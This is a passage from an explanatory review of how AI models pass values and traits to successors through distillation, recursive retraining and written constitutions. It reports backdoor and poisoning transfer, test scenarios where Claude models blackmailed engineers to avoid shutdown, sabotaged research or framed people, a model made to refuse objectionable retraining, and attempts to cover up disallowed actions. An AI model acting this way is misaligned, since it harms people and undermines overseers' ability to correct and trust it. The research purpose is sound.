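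Sampled text did pass on some of the backdoor, but the student needed far more examples. When it trained on the teacher's probabilities, 90,000 number sequences were enough. When it trained on sampled text, it first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and it did so for at most 17% of prompts with female names.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. A short calculation with a common measure of error, the squared difference between outputs, shows why.

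Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards those outputs, its weights change by:

η × JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

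η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. It moves towards the teacher whenever the trait changed the teacher's outputs on those inputs at all.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how a student can inherit a trait from unrelated data. The model's number output is u + v, and its fondness for owls is v. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Giving the teacher the trait raises its v to 1, and so its number output to 1. A student trained only on the numbers can reach 1 by changing either weight, but ordinary gradient descent changes both equally, to 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has half the teacher's fondness for owls.

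Now suppose a different model's number output is u − v. Training on the same data moves u to 0.5 and v to −0.5, so this student matches the numbers equally well, but its preference for owls falls. The effect of the data therefore depends on how the receiving model connects numbers to owls.

The theorem covers small training steps and does not predict how much of a trait the student will inherit. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. The owl experiment used a system prompt, which changes the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so the theorem can't fully explain the result, although fine-tuned teachers can also pass on a preference.

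### Students from other base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Later experiments with number sequences mostly gave the same result. Liu and colleagues tested all pairings of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and chose the sequences that should have affected each student most. Malicious answers reached 45.2% when Qwen taught Qwen but stayed below 1% in every mixed pair. The students still learned their visible task, correctly predicting 96% to 100% of the tokens in the selected sequences.

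The same held for a skill. A Nemotron student of the letter-counting Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the same model to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

Tang and colleagues examined what "the same model" means. Two models can share only their initial random weights or only the order in which they read their training data. The team ran thousands of hard-label trials with small Pythia models and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

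| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer remained in every row, and it was statistically significant in each case. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but without one the effect of sampled text was usually small.

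Soft-label distillation, in which students train on the teacher's full probabilities, was much less selective. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 mixed pairs, including pairs of different sizes and some from different families. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different base model had more effect than one made from the student's own. This may be partly because the word "bear" has the same meaning in both models, whereas a sequence of numbers probably doesn't.

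The transfer was often stronger in one direction than the other. Pythia-160M, the smallest model, passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Models also became able to pass on and to acquire a preference at different times during their original training. In the soft-label experiments, they became effective teachers between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and receptive students between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Fidelity in distillation therefore depends on the pairing of teacher and student, and testing a model as a teacher does little to predict how well it will learn as a student.

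### The argument over LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves computing by leaving the original weights fixed. For each large table of weights W₀, it learns two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here α is a scaling factor the developer sets, and r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

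In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning was an artefact of this method. In their experiments with Qwen, the transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at higher ranks. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues independently found no transfer under full fine-tuning either.

Feng and colleagues replied in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) for every rank. Low ranks need a larger rate, so the low-rank students had barely trained. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

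Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 500,000 different examples, it also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect, even though the students soon memorised them. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened the transfer at high ranks.

Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorising each sequence. As a rough illustration, if ten weights in the toy model affected the number output equally, and only one of them controlled the fondness for owls, that weight would rise by 0.1 instead of 0.5. With fewer adjustable weights, or enough varied data to constrain the others, more of the change would go to that weight.

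This reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, and Tang and colleagues independently found transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning. However, Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so their percentages show what is possible rather than what a developer would typically see.

Nief and colleagues also found that their students often expressed the preference only under the system prompt they had trained with. One student trained under Qwen's default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. For another, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate fell from 97.9% to 13.0%. This result still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the training prompt and so did not address it. If a value has to last across many situations,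 a preference that disappears when the system prompt changes hardly counts as one.

### A direction inside the model

While a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes produce a trait by adding the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations every time. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "you love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. It changes what the teacher writes about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it outputs. They argue that the student learns a similar vector when it is trained to reproduce those numbers, and so acquires the liking for cats too.

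They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, the steering vector could not change Qwen's stated preference, and students did not acquire a preference for any of the four.

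A student seems most likely to acquire what the original model already represents strongly, much as chains of Bayesian learners depend on their priors. The side effects of training also differ from model to model, which would explain why a teacher's numbers rarely pass on its traits to a student with a different base model.

Liu and colleagues, writing in September, describe how the change builds up. For each number sequence, they calculate a preference gap:

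G = ln P(sequence | trait prompt) − average of ln P(sequence | neutral prompts)

For sequences that the prompted teacher wrote, the average gap can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's output. Suppose it is 0.05, so a typical sequence is about 5% more likely under the trait prompt. Nobody could notice this in a single sequence, but over 10,000 sequences the gaps add up to about 500, which is overwhelming evidence for anyone who can compute the probabilities.

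The measurements are consistent with this explanation. A single example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with its immediate effect on the student. After 200 training steps on groups of examples with similar gaps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

Liu and colleagues then penalized the student during training whenever it moved too far in the trait's direction. In Qwen, this cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points in the animal experiments. The reductions are good evidence that the direction plays a causal role. To use the penalty as a safeguard, a developer has to know which trait to guard against.

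A single steering vector doesn't fully explain what a student inherits. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for the random-network task, and it matched the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector when the teacher's trait came from one, but not when it came from a system prompt. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' findings, although the two groups used different models and measured the vectors differently.

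The source of the signal in the numbers may also vary, so subliminal learning may not have a single mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections, such as the one between u, v and owls in the toy model, account for much of the transfer. But artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia family of models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family.

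### Teaching a student that starts from nothing

In all the subliminal experiments, the student has already learned to write fluently, and much else, before distillation begins. Hintze instead tried distillation on a student with random weights, in the last of the experiments on self-replicating models. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than Hintze could afford.

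The parent wrote documents without any prompt, and the child trained on the parent's full probabilities for them. Hintze had fine-tuned the parent to recite its genome, the short program that builds and trains the next model. The child also trained directly on the text of this program at regular intervals.

Hintze compared parent and child on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated how far the child had recovered the parent's advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, a child that scores 35% has recovered a third. The child had recovered about a third after training on 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41% recovery with more training, but a straight line fits equally well, so the eventual limit is unknown.

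The child learned the program much sooner. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the copies it wrote worked, and many matched the original character for character. A copy that a child wrote at 800 million tokens built and trained a grandchild.

The two results differ mainly because the child's training text repeated the program many times in the same words, but included the parent's knowledge only to the extent that the parent wrote it down. If a fact appears once in every 10 million tokens of the parent's writing, the child sees it about 200 times in 2 billion tokens. If it appears once in every 10 billion, there is an 82% chance that the child never sees it. Hintze found that the child kept more of the facts the parent was most confident about, and agreed with the parent most on text similar to the parent's own writing. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

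These tests measured knowledge and recitation, not values, but they show that one overall score for a student would be misleading. Hintze's child was a poor copy of its parent on the benchmarks, yet it reproduced the program's wording almost perfectly.

Tang and colleagues similarly found that training Pythia students for longer on the teacher's numbers could strengthen their preference for the teacher's favorite animal while making them worse at predicting ordinary text. A student's scores on tests of general ability therefore reveal little about which dispositions it has picked up. A developer has to test directly whether the student asks before deleting files, even if none of its training data mentioned deletion.

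## Models retrained on the output of earlier models

Most distillation experiments follow a trait through a single round of training. If developers train each new model on text from the one before it, each round's copying errors carry over into the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

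Their main experiment used a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round's training data, the models became only slightly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text and did not measure their values.

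### Why retraining resembles genetic drift

The main source of error is that each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses the mathematics of population genetics to work out the consequences. It treats what a model knows as a list of facts, capabilities and ways of behaving, each with a probability. To produce the next generation, a simulation draws n samples from the parent and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in those samples.

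This procedure is identical to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift in a finite population, with training samples in place of individuals, so even a single line of models can drift. Each generation multiplies the diversity H (here, the chance that two random outputs show different items) by 1 − 1/n on average, where n is the number of samples per generation. Half of the diversity is gone after 138 generations with 200 samples, and after about 693,000 generations with a million. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to remove much of the overall variety of a model that trains on a large dataset, but rare items are much more vulnerable.

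In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) independently proves the same match for simple text generators that choose words by their frequency. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is one in 10,000 and the batch has 10,000 words, that probability is 37%. If the word is missing, the next generator never produces it.

Common items last longer. In the Wright–Fisher model, an item that starts with 10 copies in the training set has an even chance of surviving 27 generations, and one that starts with 100 copies has an even chance of surviving about 286. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

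### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro ran the retraining loop on small networks, using data whose true frequencies were known, and found errors in two directions. Networks that generated sequences smoothed the data, giving some probability to items absent from their training data. They lost diversity more slowly than the theory predicts, but also produced items that did not belong. A network that generated images sharpened the data by overproducing whatever was already common, and it collapsed faster. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and produced only one kind after fifteen generations. When real digits made up about 10% of the training data in each round, all thirty kinds survived.

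Sharpening would matter for values because it consistently favours whichever behaviour is already more likely. Suppose an agent asks before deleting files 90% of the time, and each round of training raises the odds of asking to the power of 1.25. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that favours likely outputs, has this effect on a choice between two options. The agent would ask 94% of the time after one generation and 99.9% after five. An agent that started at 10% would fall to 0.1% after five generations. Larger training sets would not prevent this, because the shift does not come from random sampling error.

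Gilestro did not run this loop on language models, so the experiments leave open which way a chatbot's dispositions would move.

### How much fresh data a lineage needs

Developers can add verified real data to each generation's training set. In Gilestro's model, these samples come from a fixed outside source and act like immigrants into an isolated population. If each generation receives m of them among a much larger number of inherited samples, diversity no longer falls to zero. It settles at:

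H ≈ H* × 2m ÷ (2m + 1)

Here H* is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of that diversity, ten keep 95%, and a hundred keep 99.5%. Gilestro's simulations of 1,000 items agreed with the full version of this formula to within 0.5%.

The formula does not include n, the size of the training set, but only m, the number of fresh samples in it. Two outputs of a late model can each be traced back through the samples they were copied from. At each step back, the chance that both came from the same sample is about 1/n, and if they did, they are identical. The chance that one of them came from a fresh sample is about 2m/n, and if it did, they differ as often as two real samples do. The trace reaches a fresh sample before a shared one with probability 2m ÷ (2m + 1), because n cancels out. Conservation biologists use the same arithmetic when they recommend one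 migrant per generation for a small, isolated population.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to the existing data and kept the original stories. After ten generations, the original stories would make up only about a tenth of the accumulated data, but all of them would remain. If each model instead trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, it receives fewer real examples over time. Quality then declines slowly, according to work reviewed in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026).

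Other researchers express the requirement as a share of the data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps training stable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports that image models improved over the generations when 25% of the new images were real, even though those images weren't marked as real, and got worse when none were real. These findings are compatible with the count rule, because a fixed share of a large dataset is also a large number of samples. They also concern a model's overall accuracy, which is a stricter standard than keeping variety.

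The difference matters for values. Suppose every sample concerns a deletion, and in the verified samples the agent asks first 90% of the time. With ten verified samples per generation, the lineage keeps 95% of the diversity, but the same mathematics implies that its rate of asking will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing this error to one point takes about 450 verified samples per generation. A developer who cares how often a model does something therefore needs far more fresh data than one who only wants to avoid collapse.

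### A disposition that shows in one output in 10,000

Preserving overall diversity does not guarantee that any particular rare item survives. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability:

1 − e^(−mp)

Gilestro's experiments concern capabilities, so applying the results to dispositions is an extrapolation. Suppose a model shows a disposition in one output in 10,000. Ten verified samples keep 95% of the diversity but have only a 0.1% chance of including an example of the disposition. With 10,000 verified samples, the chance is 63% in each generation, and it takes about 30,000 to reach a 95% chance. These sample counts are minimums, because a single example can still drop out when the next model trains on a sample of the combined data.

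Choosing the samples well helps a great deal. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. Real data about a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, whereas the same amount spread over all ten preserved only 7%. If a model rarely asks before deleting because few of its tasks involve deletion, a developer can collect deletion tasks, and most of the samples will then show the model asking first. Collecting relevant samples is much harder for a disposition that matters in situations nobody has foreseen, such as refusing to help with a new kind of fraud.

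Gilestro links the count rule to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set. About 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on about twenty times as much data as the smallest. This gives the extension some support, because a planted behaviour is closer to a disposition than to a capability.

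However, the 63% is the chance that the training data include an example of the disposition, which is not quite the chance that the next model has it. A student model can pick up a preference from data with no mention of it, or generalise wrongly from examples of a rule.

### Losses that a lineage cannot undo

In Gilestro's basic model, an item missing from one training set has zero probability in the child, so no later generation can produce it without outside help. Biologists call a similar one-way process Muller's ratchet, the stage of mutational meltdown in which an asexual population keeps losing its least damaged individuals by chance. Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, explain that each loss, or "click" of the ratchet, is permanent because mutations that exactly reverse earlier ones are very unlikely.

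Sex can reverse a click, because two genomes with damage in different places can combine into an undamaged one. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* calculates that in a largely asexual plant, a recombination rate of only 6% restores the least damaged group within one generation cycle.

The comparison with AI models is only partial. Gilestro's simulation reproduces the permanent losses but not the build-up of harmful mutations that drives Muller's ratchet. A network that smooths can produce an item absent from its training data, so its losses need not be permanent. But the item would return at a frequency that depends on the network's bias, and that frequency may be far from the original.

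An outside source can restore a lost item only if the source still has it. In another of Gilestro's simulations, a lineage adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference and never recovered what it had lost, whatever data it received later. A developer who checks each model only against the one before it risks the same outcome, because the previous model may already have lost the disposition.

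If the developer keeps an exact copy of the first model's weights, that model can still generate fresh training samples for later models. Each new model would still be an imperfect copy, but the errors would no longer accumulate without limit.

### Merging lineages

A disposition lost in one lineage may survive in another, but training a child on the pooled output of several parents often fails to recover it. Suppose one parent in ten shows a disposition in one output in 1,000, and the child trains on 100 outputs. If all 100 come from one random parent, there is a 10% chance that this parent has the disposition and then a roughly 10% chance that it appears in the outputs, or about 1% overall. If the outputs come equally from all ten parents, the disposition's frequency in the pool is one in 10,000, and the chance that it appears is again about 1%.

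Gilestro proves that the two effects cancel for any item this rare. With 10,000 outputs, pooling is safer, since the disposition appears 63% of the time instead of 10%. But the disposition is then much rarer in the child than in the parent that had it.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin in 1867. If offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it disappeared. Genes avoid this problem because offspring inherit each one whole or not at all. Merging models can likewise preserve rare items if the merge keeps each parent's contribution intact. In Gilestro's simulation, a child that took each item from the parent in which it was strongest retained more with every additional parent, but this method requires knowing which parent to trust on each item.

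Developers often merge models by averaging their weights. They can also keep the models separate and send each question to the one trained for it, which is called routing. Gilestro compared these methods using language models fine-tuned on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy tasks, merging the weights of three small specialists gave 65% accuracy, compared with 59% for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging the weights only matched the best specialist, at 41%, while routing reached 50%. Averaging also dilutes what each model learned, which can leave a barely adequate skill too weak to be useful.

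Merging lowered performance when the parent models had learned conflicting habits. Gilestro trained pairs of models to sort the same lists in opposite directions when the question did not specify one. Each parent scored 23% to 25% on these questions, but the merged models scored 2% to 16%. Models that had trained for a long time on unrelated tasks merged without trouble.

In a longer experiment, three lineages each learned six skills over six generations. Lineages that merged with another lineage in every generation ended at 27% accuracy, while those that never merged ended at 80%. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%.

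These experiments measured skills, but values could conflict in the same way. If one agent asks before deleting files and another has learned to delete them without asking, no merged model can preserve both behaviors. Developers can look for such conflicts before merging. In 39 pairs of models, the share of questions on which the parent models disagreed had a correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging, while the distance between their weight changes had no detectable relationship with that damage.

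### Ten generations of language models

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the retraining loop on two language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with 7 billion weights each. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them to produce the next model. They ran every condition five times.

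*SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes between restarting each generation from the same base model and continuing from the previous model's weights. In the first design, errors pass between generations only through the text. Every learner also starts with the same bias, as in the chains of Bayesian learners that converge on their prior.

Guo and colleagues measured the structure of language, not values. Their most important measure was how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. They began some chains with ordinary text and others with artificial text whose grammar was completely regular, to test whether the starting text mattered. They also tried two filters, one that kept a random 70% of the passages and one that kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them. The table gives the scores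 for LLaMA-2.

| Starting text | Filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Completely regular | None | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a useful filter, the language first became slightly more systematic and then much less so. The rarest quarter of constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%, and models late in the sequence wrote "goed" for "went".

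The chains seem to have moved towards the learner's bias, but the experiment does not show that they reached it. The two unfiltered chains started 0.11 apart and finished 0.02 apart, as the theory predicts. The five runs from ordinary text also finished close together, scoring between 0.29 and 0.33. Random drift would have spread them apart, so most of the change was probably systematic.

However, the score in the unfiltered chain was still falling by about 0.02 per generation at the end. Guo and colleagues estimate from one fitted curve that the chains would be 95% of the way to a stable state by generation 17, but elsewhere they put convergence at generation 25 to 30. They inferred the models' bias from where the chains were heading and did not measure it separately.

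Part of that bias may come from how the researchers sampled the text. They used a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely tokens, and both choices make a model favor its more likely tokens. At generation 10, the score was 0.24 with a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 with a temperature of 1. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that lower temperatures speed up convergence, but it could also mean that the chains were converging on different end points.

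Selecting passages for quality may be a practical remedy. It kept the language systematic, whereas discarding passages at random made no significant difference. Riis similarly proves that, for simple text generators, rewarding quality can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse destroys. By analogy, a filter that tests whether an agent asks before deleting could preserve that rule through many rounds of retraining.

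Repeated retraining can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, a behavior much closer to a value. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that models that at first refused such requests complied with more and more of them over repeated rounds of training on their own output. The change went in one direction, which chance drift would not explain.

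Developers could miss a change like this if they track only one overall score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to shift their dispositions. The shift would not have shown up in a single score across all the questions, because it was concentrated in a few dispositions.

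## Written statements of values used to train new models

When models are trained on earlier models' output, errors build up partly because each model learns only from the one before it. A developer can instead train every new model on an exact copy of the same written statement of values, so a misunderstanding in one generation need not reach the next. But training must still get the document's content into the weights, which is much less exact than copying the file.

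Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the best-documented case. Askell and Carlsmith published the current text in January 2026 and list several Claude models among its contributors. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (*Scaling Laws*, 2026), it is about 20,000 words long and is used in both supervised learning, where a model trains on example texts, and reinforcement learning, where training strengthens responses that score well. An earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails and less on judging each situation (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

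OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), consists of direct instructions to the model, apart from an overview and some commentary. The instructions include hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and defaults that users or developers can change. Under the guidance on side effects, models should minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, which covers deletion without naming it.

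In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

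A written statement of values can name specific preferences or describe good character in general, and the choice affects how anyone can judge fidelity. A tester can check fairly easily whether an agent prefers reversible actions. A description of good character applies to many more situations, but two models could both fit it and still disagree about whether to ask before deleting an old log file.

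### From one document to thousands

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turns Claude's constitution into training documents. An existing Claude model lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype with the whole constitution in its context. A new instance of Claude rewrites each draft to fit the constitution better, and a final check removes any that still conflict with it. Some of the documents are deliberately neutral or critical, like real writing about a company's policies.

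The new model therefore learns mostly from paraphrases. Since the writer has the original statement in view each time, a slip in one document doesn't carry over into the next, and thousands of other documents can outweigh it. But more documents don't outweigh a bias that the writer brings to all of them, because each one repeats it.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) gives a possible example. Lundqvist was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for a similar set of documents, meant to make a model accept correction and retraining even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that Lundqvist had not asked for, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had seen, although the method worked for the other unintuitive beliefs that Lundqvist tried. This is one user's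 anecdote, and consent to retraining may be harder to teach, but the instruction was clear and Claude introduced the error before training began.

Older Claude models helped write the constitution, so the document is not fully independent of earlier models. The text they contributed might pass on preferences that no reader can see in it, as can happen in distillation.

### Training on principles and training on similar cases

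Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop a kind of misconduct seen in tests with fictional scenarios, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios similar to the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 records in which the AI resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write its responses under an extra system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed that prompt before training. The AI in these records still acted correctly, but it more often explained why.

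In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, one user manages the security of a power grid and wonders whether to let automated defences act without human approval. These conversations differ a great deal from the test because Claude faces no temptation itself and has no tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
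| Similar cases in which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice was about 28 times as efficient as training on the largest set of cases similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the test suppressed misconduct in the test but did not reduce it in the broader assessment. A developer who relied on the original test could therefore mistake a narrow change for a general one.

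In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting, so a model that often failed the test produced the material that taught it to pass. In the distillation experiments, students fell short of their teachers, whereas here the constitution seems to have supplied a standard that the teacher could apply when editing but did not reliably act on.

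These results support teaching reasons along with actions, although the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. The advice also covered different topics and went through more rounds of editing than the first set of cases.

### Knowing the document and acting on it

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large, well-made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding more text kept lowering the rate up to 350 million tokens, about 10,000 times the length of the published constitution. Even if the text is copied perfectly, a model evidently needs far more material than the constitution to absorb it, and in this experiment the training reduced blackmail without eliminating it.

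Kutasov and colleagues think that where a model's safety training has gaps, it falls back on expectations from its original training, so it treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in science fiction often do. Chains of Bayesian learners similarly fall back on their prior. The training stories were meant to change the model's prior by giving it better examples of how AIs behave. Their success supports this explanation but doesn't exclude others.

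A model could also memorise the constitution without adopting it. To check for this, the researchers compared models' scores for recalling the text with their scores on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. Models that remembered more also tended to behave better, but some had trained on more material than others, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

Other results suggest that part of what the models learned was about a character called Claude. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference remained in the released model Claude Opus 4.5. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. An agent can learn as a fact that Claude asks before deleting files, but if it doesn't always act as Claude, it has only partly acquired the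 value.

Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Those three kept their advantage. This is useful evidence that the gains persist, but the later training pushed towards the same values, so it doesn't show whether they would survive training that rewarded something else. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

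### How far the training carries

Anthropic's summary of the work, reposted as *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less impressive than they sound because both models had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on similar scenarios.

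In December 2026, Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

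The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues give good evidence that some training carries over to new situations much better than other training, though they tested mainly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 and warn that their tests may miss harmful behaviour. Lindsey's statement is about how well such training carries over in practice, including in later models that do more on their own. A perfect score on a blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted the rest of the constitution.

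### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a statement of values that Claude Opus 4.5 had stored in its weights. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his LessWrong post about the discovery. Weiss was trying to extract the newly released model's system prompt. Models often invent parts of their system prompts when asked for them, but this one repeatedly included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed unusually specific. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found no difference except one missing parenthetical remark. The full text he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long.

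*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes the text, which was not in the system prompt, as something the model had learned in training. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text was "based on a real document" used to train Claude.

Such close agreement requires very accurate recall. If a model got each token right with a probability of 0.999, a text of 14,000 tokens would contain 14 errors on average, and fewer than one copy in a million would be flawless. To have a 50% chance of producing a flawless copy, the model would need a probability of about 0.99995 per token. Weiss's ten versions may have covered only part of the text, so these figures illustrate the difficulty and don't measure Claude's accuracy.

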